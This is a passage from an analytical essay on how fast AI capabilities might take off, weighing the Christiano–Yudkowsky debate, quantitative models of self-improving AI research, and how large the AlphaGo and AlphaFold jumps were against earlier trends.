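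Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The company's apparent leap in ability is so large only because it had ignored an obvious improvement for years. Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to make that mistake.

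Yudkowsky granted that the curve might look different when people are aiming at generality, but he still thought evolution had revealed something about what designs are possible. Natural selection adds a limited number of genes at a time, and adding a limited number to an ape produced an animal that can do nuclear physics, even though none of its ancestors were selected for that ability. A small change to a mind can therefore make it capable in many new domains at once. Christiano's explanation accounts for why evolution took so long to find the change, but it doesn't show that AI developers will get there in small, useful steps.

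He illustrated the point with an analogy to cheetahs. For most of history, human intelligence produced nothing that could outrun a cheetah. An investor who cared only about running speed and could copy any successful animal would have kept improving muscles and tendons, and ignored humans until they were about to build cars. By then it would have been far too late to compete. General AI might attract little investment for the same reason, if its early versions are worse than specialised machines at every job that pays.

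Christiano thinks this compares the wrong things. He cares less about whether an early general AI makes a good robot than whether it can help engineers design robots and, above all, AI. Evolution had no equivalent, because early humans couldn't help natural selection produce better cheetahs. A mediocre general AI could help researchers straight away, so he expects it to be extremely valuable, and to attract huge investment, years before a great one exists.

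This seems to me the strongest reply of the exchange.

It fails only if general AI stays useless for research until it is almost complete. Steven Byrnes, a later defender of the fast view, argued something close to this.

### Small firms and large coalitions

Christiano conceded that human evolution resembled Yudkowsky's forecast in one way. A single species took nearly everything, and he estimated that its nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind. He didn't expect the same of AI because companies, unlike species, can raise huge sums, hire thousands of people and pool their work. He expected large coalitions of this kind to beat small ones systematically.

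Yudkowsky said he couldn't reconcile that with the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small startups were often better than Microsoft, which had to fight them by means other than superior technology. Small teams beat big corporations less often now, and he attributed this mainly to regulation, not to any change in how innovation works.

Christiano answered that AI also needs hardware. He guessed that a year of progress in AI software is worth about as much as doubling the hardware. On that estimate, a small team three years ahead in software has an eightfold (2³) advantage, which a rival with more than eight times as many chips can overcome. A brilliant small team would therefore need many chips of its own, or a partner who had them. He allowed that the small team could still end up with much of the power in such a partnership if software research can't be divided among many people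 and some teams are much better at it than others.

Yudkowsky also argued from differences between individuals. He had heard that Steve Jobs searched for a successor and couldn't find anybody 90% as good, although there are billions of people with nearly identical brains and Apple could pay almost anything. If even the best humans can lack close rivals, he saw no reason why the leading AI project should have any. Christiano didn't see what differences between people had to do with the pace of technology. Shulman thought ordinary statistics on ability, wealth and market share already covered cases like Jobs. From those statistics, he expected the leader in a new technology to be between a few months and a few years ahead, often with one dominant firm. That is more lopsided than Hanson's picture, and it agrees with what Yudkowsky saw in DeepMind. But a lead of a few years over other companies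 falls far short of outgrowing the rest of the world.

### Byrnes and the brain in a box

By 2025 most AI safety researchers expected large language models, which learn by predicting human text, to develop more or less continuously into superintelligence. Byrnes disagreed in *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement* (2025), where he expects superintelligence to come from a different method, closer to how the human brain learns. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive that existing AI can't do, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A hundred researchers would complete 30 person-years of work in under four months. He contrasts his figure with the millions of person-years that he takes from *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario.

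If language models are not on the path to superintelligence, their steady improvement is no argument against a sudden takeoff by some other route. Byrnes also draws on board games, but he looks at how a single program learns, whereas Yudkowsky looked at the sudden change in the field of Go, which neglect can explain. AlphaZero learns laboriously from scratch, but once it plays as well as a skilled human, it needs very little more to become strongly superhuman. Language models reach roughly human performance early because they imitate people. A brain-like AI would have no such shortcut, so most of the work would come before it was useful, leaving little to do afterwards.

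Byrnes grants Christiano that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions are the original Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are small things, which fits Christiano's claim that surprises get milder as the stakes rise. Byrnes's better argument is to challenge anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name the bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

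A commenter named Ryan pointed to computing power. He argued that an early version of the AI might match top human experts only by using 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that making it more efficient would take a while. In the meantime, somebody with a huge cluster of chips could run the inefficient version and automate large parts of AI research. Ryan expected this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

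He also put numbers on the comparison with AlphaZero, measuring skill in standard deviations among human Go players. He took a skilled player to be two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program to be about 7.5. A tenfold increase in computation seems to buy AlphaZero between two and four standard deviations, so he estimated that the climb takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held for the whole climb of 5.5, it would take

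$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much computation. The steepest evidence comes from one training run of AlphaGo Zero, which passed from about the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best between its 15th and 40th hours. Ryan warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and that the larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels.

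Byrnes replied to the point that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He compared language models to the older Go programs, which were already fairly good, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Ryan pointed out that if the analogy holds, language models will do a substantial share of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans. That sequence is much slower and more visible than Byrnes expects.

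## The view that takeoff speed depends on feedback and not on jumps

Shulman could expect both smooth progress and an intelligence explosion because gains from a feedback loop compound, so progress can become very fast without any single large step. AI Impacts notes that each step in such a loop is only a little quicker than the one before, so the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look like one to people living through it.

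If takeoff speed depends on feedback and not on jumps, the leaps in Go and protein folding are nearly irrelevant to it. Takeoff would be fast if the feedback loop were strong and slow if it were weak, no matter how many jumps had occurred.

### Shulman's forecast

When Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about the economics of AI, Shulman listed industries where he thought regulation would barely slow automation, including warehouses, software and sales. He expected AI to create a great deal of value there before it reached human level, because vast experience could make up for weaker general intelligence. Its effect on the economy would then accelerate, partly because later AI could manage its own introduction. But he thought the flaws that kept AI from doing AI research unaided would also limit it in other jobs. Once AI could do so much, research on AI and hardware would pay so well that it would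 draw a lot of AI labour.

So the growth figures would give some warning, though perhaps not much. By Christiano's test, the forecast could count as a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on whether the earlier boom had already doubled world output over four years.

The intelligence explosion Shulman described didn't require a sudden jump, and Yudkowsky asked what would persuade him that he was wrong about smooth progress. Shulman said he would be persuaded by a big kink in the error curves for automated programming, or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kink would have to come from one group's discovery rather than from more computing power, and be much bigger than the effect of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his own view, but he wouldn't predict any within three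 years.

### How strong the loop has to be

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the explosion may not follow if ideas keep getting harder to find. AI Impacts was sceptical for the related reason that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

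*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as an example of feedback speeding up growth. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people produced more food and more ideas for producing it.

AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought offered a quantitative model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with a single AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that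 takes 18, the three doublings last two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Any number of doublings would then fit into eight months, so something outside the model would have to stop them.

The general rule needs one number. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work people or machines have ever put in. Quality includes new abilities as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. If *A* is quality and *I* is cumulative effort, then *A* is proportional to *I*<sup>r</sup>. To double *A*, researchers must multiply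 *I* by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so every doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new work as the one before. But if AI does all the research on fixed hardware, every doubling of quality also doubles the amount of work it does in a day. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is therefore

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes about 71% as long. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take 84 days. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the same improvement takes about 300 days.

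The second result is that even a slowing feedback loop could improve software thirtyfold in its first year. Eth and Davidson guess that the best systems were improving at roughly this rate in 2025, when chips and spending were growing too, but the thirtyfold gain would start from AI that could already replace AI researchers. The starting pace of one doubling a month is also a guess. When they wrote, they put the pace at one doubling every six months or so, and they thought that millions of automated researchers might cut that to a month or two.

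### Estimates of the return

Researchers can estimate *r* before research is automated, using years of data on human research. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, it estimated an *r* of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought gives these four estimates less weight than the one for image recognition, and reports that Epoch's preliminary work on language models pointed to a value at least as high as 1.4.

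These figures measure only efficiency. Allowing for new abilities raises them, and limits on computing power lower them. According to Davidson and colleagues, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made both adjustments in 2025 and arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, while Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. At 0.4, each doubling would take longer than the last, while at 3.6 the doubling time would shrink much faster than at 1.2. Davidson and colleagues gave about even odds that software alone could sustain acceleration if no human decision slowed it down.

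They were more confident about larger loops, putting the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI also designed better chips, and about 90% if robots built the chip factories as well. The returns from the separate loops add together, so an explosion could still happen if *r* for software were disappointing. It would then depend on factories, which take longer to build than software takes to copy, and which local opposition can block.

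### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory that doubled its staff without buying more chips would not double its research. An estimate of *r* that counts only staff therefore overstates their contribution, because the gains came partly from growth in computing.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) counts both computing and labour as research inputs. In its figures, software efficiency grows about threefold each year, research computing about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, the return to all inputs together is just under 1. Automated researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would increase only labour, so the effective return would fall to about a third of that.

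To see what this does to the pace, let *s* be the number of times research effort doubles when software quality doubles. Eth and Davidson's simple model has *s* = 1. The ratio between successive doublings becomes

$$2^{1/r - s}$$

and progress accelerates only if *r* × *s* is above 1. With *r* at 0.96 and *s* at one-third, each doubling takes about 64% longer than the last. Software would need an *r* above 3 to escape the bottleneck.

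Forethought answers that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If that amount halves whenever software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, *s* returns to 1 and the bottleneck disappears. This argument depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, the same chips can run no more of those tests than before. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear how the need for experiments changes as models grow. They also report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing was inconclusive.

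Training could be another bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs, and small ones much less. In the extreme case, a new algorithm gives no benefit until somebody has enough chips to use it, so automated researchers' ideas would have to wait for hardware. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on doing research in parallel could also delay a runaway acceleration, even after AI takes over the research.

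Experiments could settle some of this. Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover. These experiments would be expensive, but being wrong about an intelligence explosion would be much worse.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Most of this argument concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, of the AI-testing organisation METR, and his co-authors asked in September 2026 whether the feedback loop was already strong enough to accelerate progress without more staff or chips.

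They took *r* to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With *r* at 1, that gain would have to double research effort, or raise research productivity by roughly 15% per point.

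The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, or an *s* of roughly 0.56. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

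They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be strengthening. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and each new model probably adds more to research than earlier ones did. (OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.)

The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. Anson Ho, in one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year once every part of building a model is counted. If research inputs were still only tripling, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would already exceed it. Inputs have probably been growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again, but nobody outside the companies can check by how much. "Not yet"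 is the best reading of the public numbers, but I would not put much weight on it. Companies could make the answer firmer by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI.

A self-sustaining loop might also be narrower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" implies. AI could get much better at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as optimising code, and remain mediocre at other tasks. AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which one part of AI development advances quickly until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Such a spurt might have little effect on world output.

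### What a jump could still change

A catch-up jump is a bad guide to *r* because much of the work behind it happened in other domains. People who bring an existing method into a lagging domain get a large improvement for little effort, so the return looks enormous if one counts only the effort in that domain. AI research as a whole has no more advanced field to take methods from.

A jump also doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards, because it only moves the process further along the same curve. Suppose a discovery improves AI software eightfold overnight, the equivalent of three ordinary doublings, and AI does all the research on fixed chips. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes about 2.4 times as long as it would have taken before the discovery. If *r* is 2, it takes about a third as long.

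Davidson and colleagues treat how long the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes as a separate question from whether progress then accelerates. The shift could be gradual, with AI taking over one research task after another while *s* rises slowly. Or AI could lack some ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and people might still be needed until a method from another field supplied it. *s* might then rise within months, much as the Atlantic record fell once aircraft had the range to cross.

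Go and protein folding provide evidence about how likely the second, sudden kind of start is. That likelihood matters because Shulman's economic warning depends on a period when AI is useful but flawed, and a sudden start could shorten that period.

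## How large the jumps in Go and protein folding were, and what effort came before them

The size of the jump in Go depends on the unit of playing strength, and Go players use several. They rank amateurs and professionals on separate scales of *dan* grades. They also compare two players by handicap, the number of extra stones that the weaker one must place on the board at the start to make the game even. The third unit is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess, which depends only on wins and losses. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player can expect to win a share of their games equal to

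$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time, and a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. DeepMind counted one stone as 230 points.

### The trend in Go and the departure from it

When estimating the jump during the September 2021 debate, Christiano said Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 until 2015, citing a graph drawn before AlphaGo existed. He also said the best programs of 2012 played like amateurs of four or five dan.

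The results of exhibition games against professionals are roughly consistent with his account. In 2010 the program MogoTW beat a professional with a seven-stone handicap. Zen beat a stronger professional in 2012 with five stones and then with four, and Crazy Stone won with four in 2013. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, top professionals could still give the best programs three stones and win just before AlphaGo. The programs therefore improved by about one stone a year at first and more slowly after 2012, though a handful of games against different opponents can't establish a precise rate.

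Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported AlphaGo's first test results in *AlphaGo*. Running on a single machine, the program won 499 of 500 games against the strongest other programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves. Under the Elo formula, 499 wins in 500 games implies a lead of about 1,080 points. One more loss would have reduced that to about 960, so ratings are imprecise when one side nearly always wins.

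AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games in 2015, but only 3–2 in faster games. Christiano put this version four to five stones above the programs of 2012, which is barely ahead of the trend of one stone a year. Most of the departure from the trend came from later versions, based on Christiano's rate of 200 rating points a year and the approximate ratings that Google DeepMind (2017) published.

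| Program | Year | Approximate Elo | Points above Crazy Stone | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 (Christiano's date) | 1,900 | | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,100 | 1,200 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,800 | 2,900 | 9.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | over 5,000 | over 3,100 | over 10.5 |

Christiano read the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the 2012 programs as about 3,200 points. With AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity, that gives

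$$D = \frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

Christiano then made two corrections. AlphaGo Zero played on better hardware, which he thought accounted for at least two of the years. DeepMind had also based the highest ratings partly on games between its own programs, and he thought such games exaggerate differences at the top, because a new version can learn to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses without being as much better against other opponents. These corrections lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years. He later added that his best guess was probably ten.

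How many years ahead AlphaGo Zero was depends heavily on the old rate of progress, which Christiano only estimated. It would have been less than six years ahead if programs had been gaining 300 points a year, and 16 years ahead if they had been gaining 150.

The length of the lead also depends on the starting date. Christiano counted from 2012, but Crazy Stone's rating may belong to a newer version, because Silver and Hassabis described AlphaGo's opponents as the top programs of early 2016. Counting from 2015 would make the lead 14 years.

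Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether these gains were also sudden inside DeepMind, or whether outsiders saw only the finished products. It also asks how many attempts DeepMind made before it arrived at AlphaGo's design. The published versions give a partial answer. They gained about 1,900 points between 2015 and 2017, or 950 a year, nearly five times the old rate. AlphaGo therefore began a period of much faster progress, and no single version accounts for the whole lead.

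### Yudkowsky's objection to stones

Christiano first did the calculation in stones and got a smaller answer. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. After allowing about three stones for computing power, he suggested six years.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like drawn in pawn handicaps, and said the obvious measure was Elo. His own sense of Go was that going from a five-dan amateur to a nine-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap.

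He also doubted that the older programs had been as strong as five-dan amateurs, since they might have earned the rank under narrow conditions. His doubt had some basis, because Zen reached five dan on an internet server in 2011 by playing games at 15 seconds a move, which gives a human little time to think. But its handicap wins in 2012 suggest that it wasn't much weaker than its rank.

Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, so nobody had chosen it in hindsight. He also said he used "stone" to mean a fixed 230 Elo points, which is what one handicap stone is worth among ordinary amateurs. At the top of the game, 230 points may not correspond to one handicap stone, so his figure of eight stones doesn't mean that AlphaGo Zero could have given its predecessor eight stones and won.

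Yudkowsky was right that the unit mattered, because Christiano's estimate rose from six years to about ten when he recalculated in Elo. But even in Elo, the first AlphaGo wasn't a large departure from the trend. The version that beat Fan Hui was about three years ahead of the trend, and the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, was about five years ahead. Programs were due to pass the best humans within a few years anyway. DeepMind's programs then surpassed the best humans by a more surprising margin.

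### What DeepMind brought to Go

Before DeepMind, computer Go was a small research field. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on protein structure prediction, compared the two fields and wrote that only a handful of researchers had worked on Go and that it had no direct applications. Go programs competed at events such as the Computer Olympiad.

Christiano said that AlphaGo involved much more engineering than any previous attempt at Go, and that its later gains used far more computing power than earlier projects had. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman agreed and said DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. He had used this analysis to bet on AlphaGo before it played Lee Sedol. The increase in effort was clearly large, but its size is unknown because neither Christiano nor Shulman said how much was spent on AlphaGo or on earlier Go programs.

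The other teams didn't catch up at once. Months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 without a handicap, rival programs were taking handicaps of two or three stones against professionals and often losing, according to computer-go.info's records from July and August 2016. In one of those games, Zen beat a nine-dan professional when given a two-stone handicap.

### How the protein contest works

Protein structure prediction has a better public record than Go, because since the 1990s researchers have tested their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), held every two years. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. Competitors receive the sequence of amino acids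 and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, typically have three weeks to return a predicted shape.

Some of the proteins resemble ones with known shapes, which competitors can use as templates. The harder category, *free modelling*, covers proteins with no detectable relative among known structures. The organisers choose difficult cases, and a newly solved protein picked at random would usually be easier to predict.

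The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes the calculation. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

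An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If a prediction places 30% of the atoms within one ångström, 50% within two, 70% within four and 90% within eight, it scores 60, the average of the four percentages.

A random guess scores around 20. At about 50, the overall shape is roughly right, and at about 70 it is accurate. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are right too. Gains therefore get harder near the top, and going from 80 to 90 may represent more scientific progress than going from 40 to 50.

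### The jump in 2018

automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a blog post based on AlQuraishi's work, puts the best GDT score at about 40 in 2016 and 58 in 2018, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold. AlQuraishi competed in the 2018 contest himself. In AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he calculated that the gain was about 1.8 times the average between recent contests. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, which puts AlphaFold 1.6 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count so small a departure as a discontinuity.

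AlQuraishi took his trend from the contests between 2012 and 2016 and told readers to treat it with great caution. Scores had been almost flat for about ten years before that. Including the flat decade would give a much slower rate of progress, and so a much larger jump relative to the trend. Academic groups had ended the stagnation before DeepMind arrived. By AlQuraishi's account, they gained about as much between 2014 and 2016 as AlphaFold added to the record in 2018, though their progress drew few headlines.

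The main idea was to look for amino acids that evolve together. If two of them touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, even when they are far apart along the chain. Researchers could therefore guess which pairs touched by comparing the sequences of related proteins. *Starting at Go* dates the shift to such statistical methods to around 2010, when it was becoming clear that simulating the physics directly would not be accurate enough. Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's group made the guesses more accurate by using the kind of deep neural networks that had succeeded at image recognition.

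AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids instead of contacts, and Xu had independently made the same change. But Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold kept the probability of every distance. DeepMind's researchers turned these probabilities into a smooth function whose value was lower for more probable protein shapes, then used a standard program to adjust the shape until the value stopped falling. Halfway through the contest, they found that this worked well enough to replace the complicated folding software they had been using.

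AlphaFold's lead looks larger when measured by summed z-scores, which show how far each entry stands above the average of all entries. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives it a total of 52.8 in free modelling, against 36.6 for the runner-up. A good prediction earns the highest z-score when other groups did badly on the same protein, so a method with unusual strengths can score higher than its average accuracy would suggest.

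The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, still used contacts, but it had much better folding software than Xu. AlQuraishi thought combining Xu's distances with Zhang's software might have rivalled AlphaFold, but nobody had tried it because the two groups were competing and kept their work secret from each other.

### The jump in 2020

Two years later, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT score of 92.4. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best for only a third. According to notes quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as small as the errors in the experiments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

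At the rate implied by the 2018 comparison, about five points a year, the path from 40 in 2016 to 92.4 in 2020 comes to

$$D = \frac{92.4 - 40}{5} - 4 \approx 6.5 \text{ years}$$

Of this, 1.6 years came in 2018 and nearly five in 2020. The calculation is rough, partly because the earlier scores are averages for the free-modelling proteins, while 92.4 is the median for all proteins, including easier ones, which makes the jump look too large. The calculation also assumes a straight-line trend, which makes the jump look too small because the last few points are harder to gain than the rest.

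AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected most predictions to pass a score of 90 until the late 2020s, seven to nine years later. He compared the result to having 2020's image recognition in 2012. A lead of five to nine years seems reasonable, close to Christiano's estimate for Go. But AlphaGo Zero's lead built up over several published versions, whereas most of AlphaFold's appeared between one contest and the next.

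AlphaFold 2 was a complete redesign. Earlier methods summarised the related sequences as statistics about pairs of amino acids before giving them to a neural network. AlphaFold 2 took in the sequences themselves, so it could use information that the summaries lost. It repeatedly updated its estimate of how each pair of amino acids was related and used those estimates to reinterpret the sequences.

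The network also had some geometry built in. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. A method that predicts each distance separately can easily break this rule and describe an impossible shape. AlphaFold 2 therefore updated its estimate of the relation between A and C partly from its estimates of how each relates to B. A second part of the network turned the estimates into positions in space, and the network refined its results by feeding them back through itself. DeepMind could train all these parts together to make the final shape more accurate.

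*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that other groups also made major gains in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 outperformed a field that was itself improving quickly by its own standards.

### A crowded field with few engineers

AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups working on protein structure prediction in 2018, with probably low hundreds of researchers in total. They had decades of experience and, collectively, a fair amount of computing power. DeepMind's team had about ten researchers. Many more people were working on protein structure prediction than had worked on Go, and they were all competing on the same published score.

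Governments and universities had also paid for the data. Experimenters had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins and made them public. Jumper and colleagues estimate that a single structure can take months or years to work out. Cheap DNA sequencing had supplied huge numbers of related sequences to compare. DeepMind got all of this data for free, and would have had little to train either version of AlphaFold on without it.

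Yet AlQuraishi called the field badly neglected. University laboratories employed almost no research engineers at competitive salaries, although these engineers do much of the work of training large models. Students and junior researchers moved on every few years. The contest, held every two years, encouraged groups to hide their discoveries until the results came out, so several would solve the same problem separately. Colleagues at DeepMind could share results constantly.

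He criticized the drug companies most harshly. They had hundreds of thousands of employees and far more to gain from protein structures than Google did, but they had spent virtually nothing on new prediction methods. He wrote that it would be absurd for a drug company to beat every technology company in an image-recognition contest, because technology companies invest in research close to their business.

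So the field had plenty of scientists and data, but little commercial money or professional engineering. Whether it was neglected, as the neglect explanation claims, depends on which of these one measures.

### Money, hardware and ideas

Better hardware during play accounts for only part of the jump in Go. Christiano attributed to it one of the four or five extra stones of strength that the first AlphaGo gained, and at least two of the 11 years of progress that AlphaGo Zero represented. Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's network for choosing moves could beat the best existing programs without looking ahead, even though those programs searched huge numbers of continuations. They added that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

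Most of the ideas behind DeepMind's Go program came from outside Go. Researchers had been using random simulated games to guide their programs' search since 2006, and DeepMind kept that method. It added deep neural networks, which learned from 30 million moves by human experts to predict the next move correctly 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the best chess programs as so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to other problems would take a lot of human work, so computer chess would have been hard to borrow from, though it was a more obvious source.

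It is harder to separate the effect of those ideas from the effect of the money. A neural network's performance depends on its training, and DeepMind paid for far more training than any earlier Go project could have afforded. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo and played better, which was an advance in ideas, but DeepMind's engineers needed Google's computers to find out that it worked. Issawiki points to a proposed experiment that could help separate the causes. Researchers would get modern hardware but only the knowledge of neural networks that existed in the 1970s or 1980s, and would see how much of today's performance they could reproduce. If they could reproduce most of it, that would suggest most of the improvement came from hardware.

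AlQuraishi roughly divided the 18 points gained between 2016 and the first AlphaFold. About ten reflect progress the field made without DeepMind, since the runner-up also improved by about as much as the field usually does between contests. He credited about half of the remaining eight to AlphaFold's simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering of the network that predicted distances. He thought the team probably wouldn't have found the simple ideas without the people and computers to test many complicated ones first.

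If half of the advantage came from ideas, other groups should have been able to copy it with little effort, and to a large extent they did. DeepMind's talks in 2018 gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results straight away. Before the next contest, academics had built a very similar system, trRosetta, which they also used to design new proteins.

Ideas seem to account for more of the jump in AlphaFold 2. Training it took about 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks, which was a lot for a university but ordinary for a technology company. Jumper and colleagues tested versions of the network with parts removed. It could still produce accurate structures with only one of its two methods for updating the relations between amino acids, and it reached high accuracy without the extra training data that DeepMind had made from the network's own predictions. No single technique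 produced the jump, and buying more chips for the 2018 design would not have supplied the new techniques.

Money and hardware still affected who got the ideas working first. AlQuraishi's laboratory had spent two years on neural networks that handle rotations in space correctly, and he recognised this as one of the ingredients of AlphaFold 2. But the networks needed a lot of computing power, which had slowed the laboratory's work. He thought that if DeepMind's research had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have published the same ideas in that time.

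## Who was surprised, and what missed forecasts show

AlphaGo and AlphaFold surprised many experts, and people often cite that surprise as evidence that capability can rise abruptly. A missed forecast supports that view only if progress sped up beyond its earlier trend. The forecaster may instead have expected slower progress than the trend already implied, or a laboratory may have made progress in secret and shown it all at once.

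A little arithmetic separates a broken trend from a forecaster's pessimism. If someone expected a result in year *F*, the earlier trend pointed to year *T*, and the result came in year *A*, then

$$F - A = (F - T) + (T - A)$$

*F* − *T* measures the forecaster's pessimism, and *T* − *A* measures how far the result was ahead of the trend. Secrecy doesn't increase either gap, because it only hides the intermediate steps.

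### Go before AlphaGo

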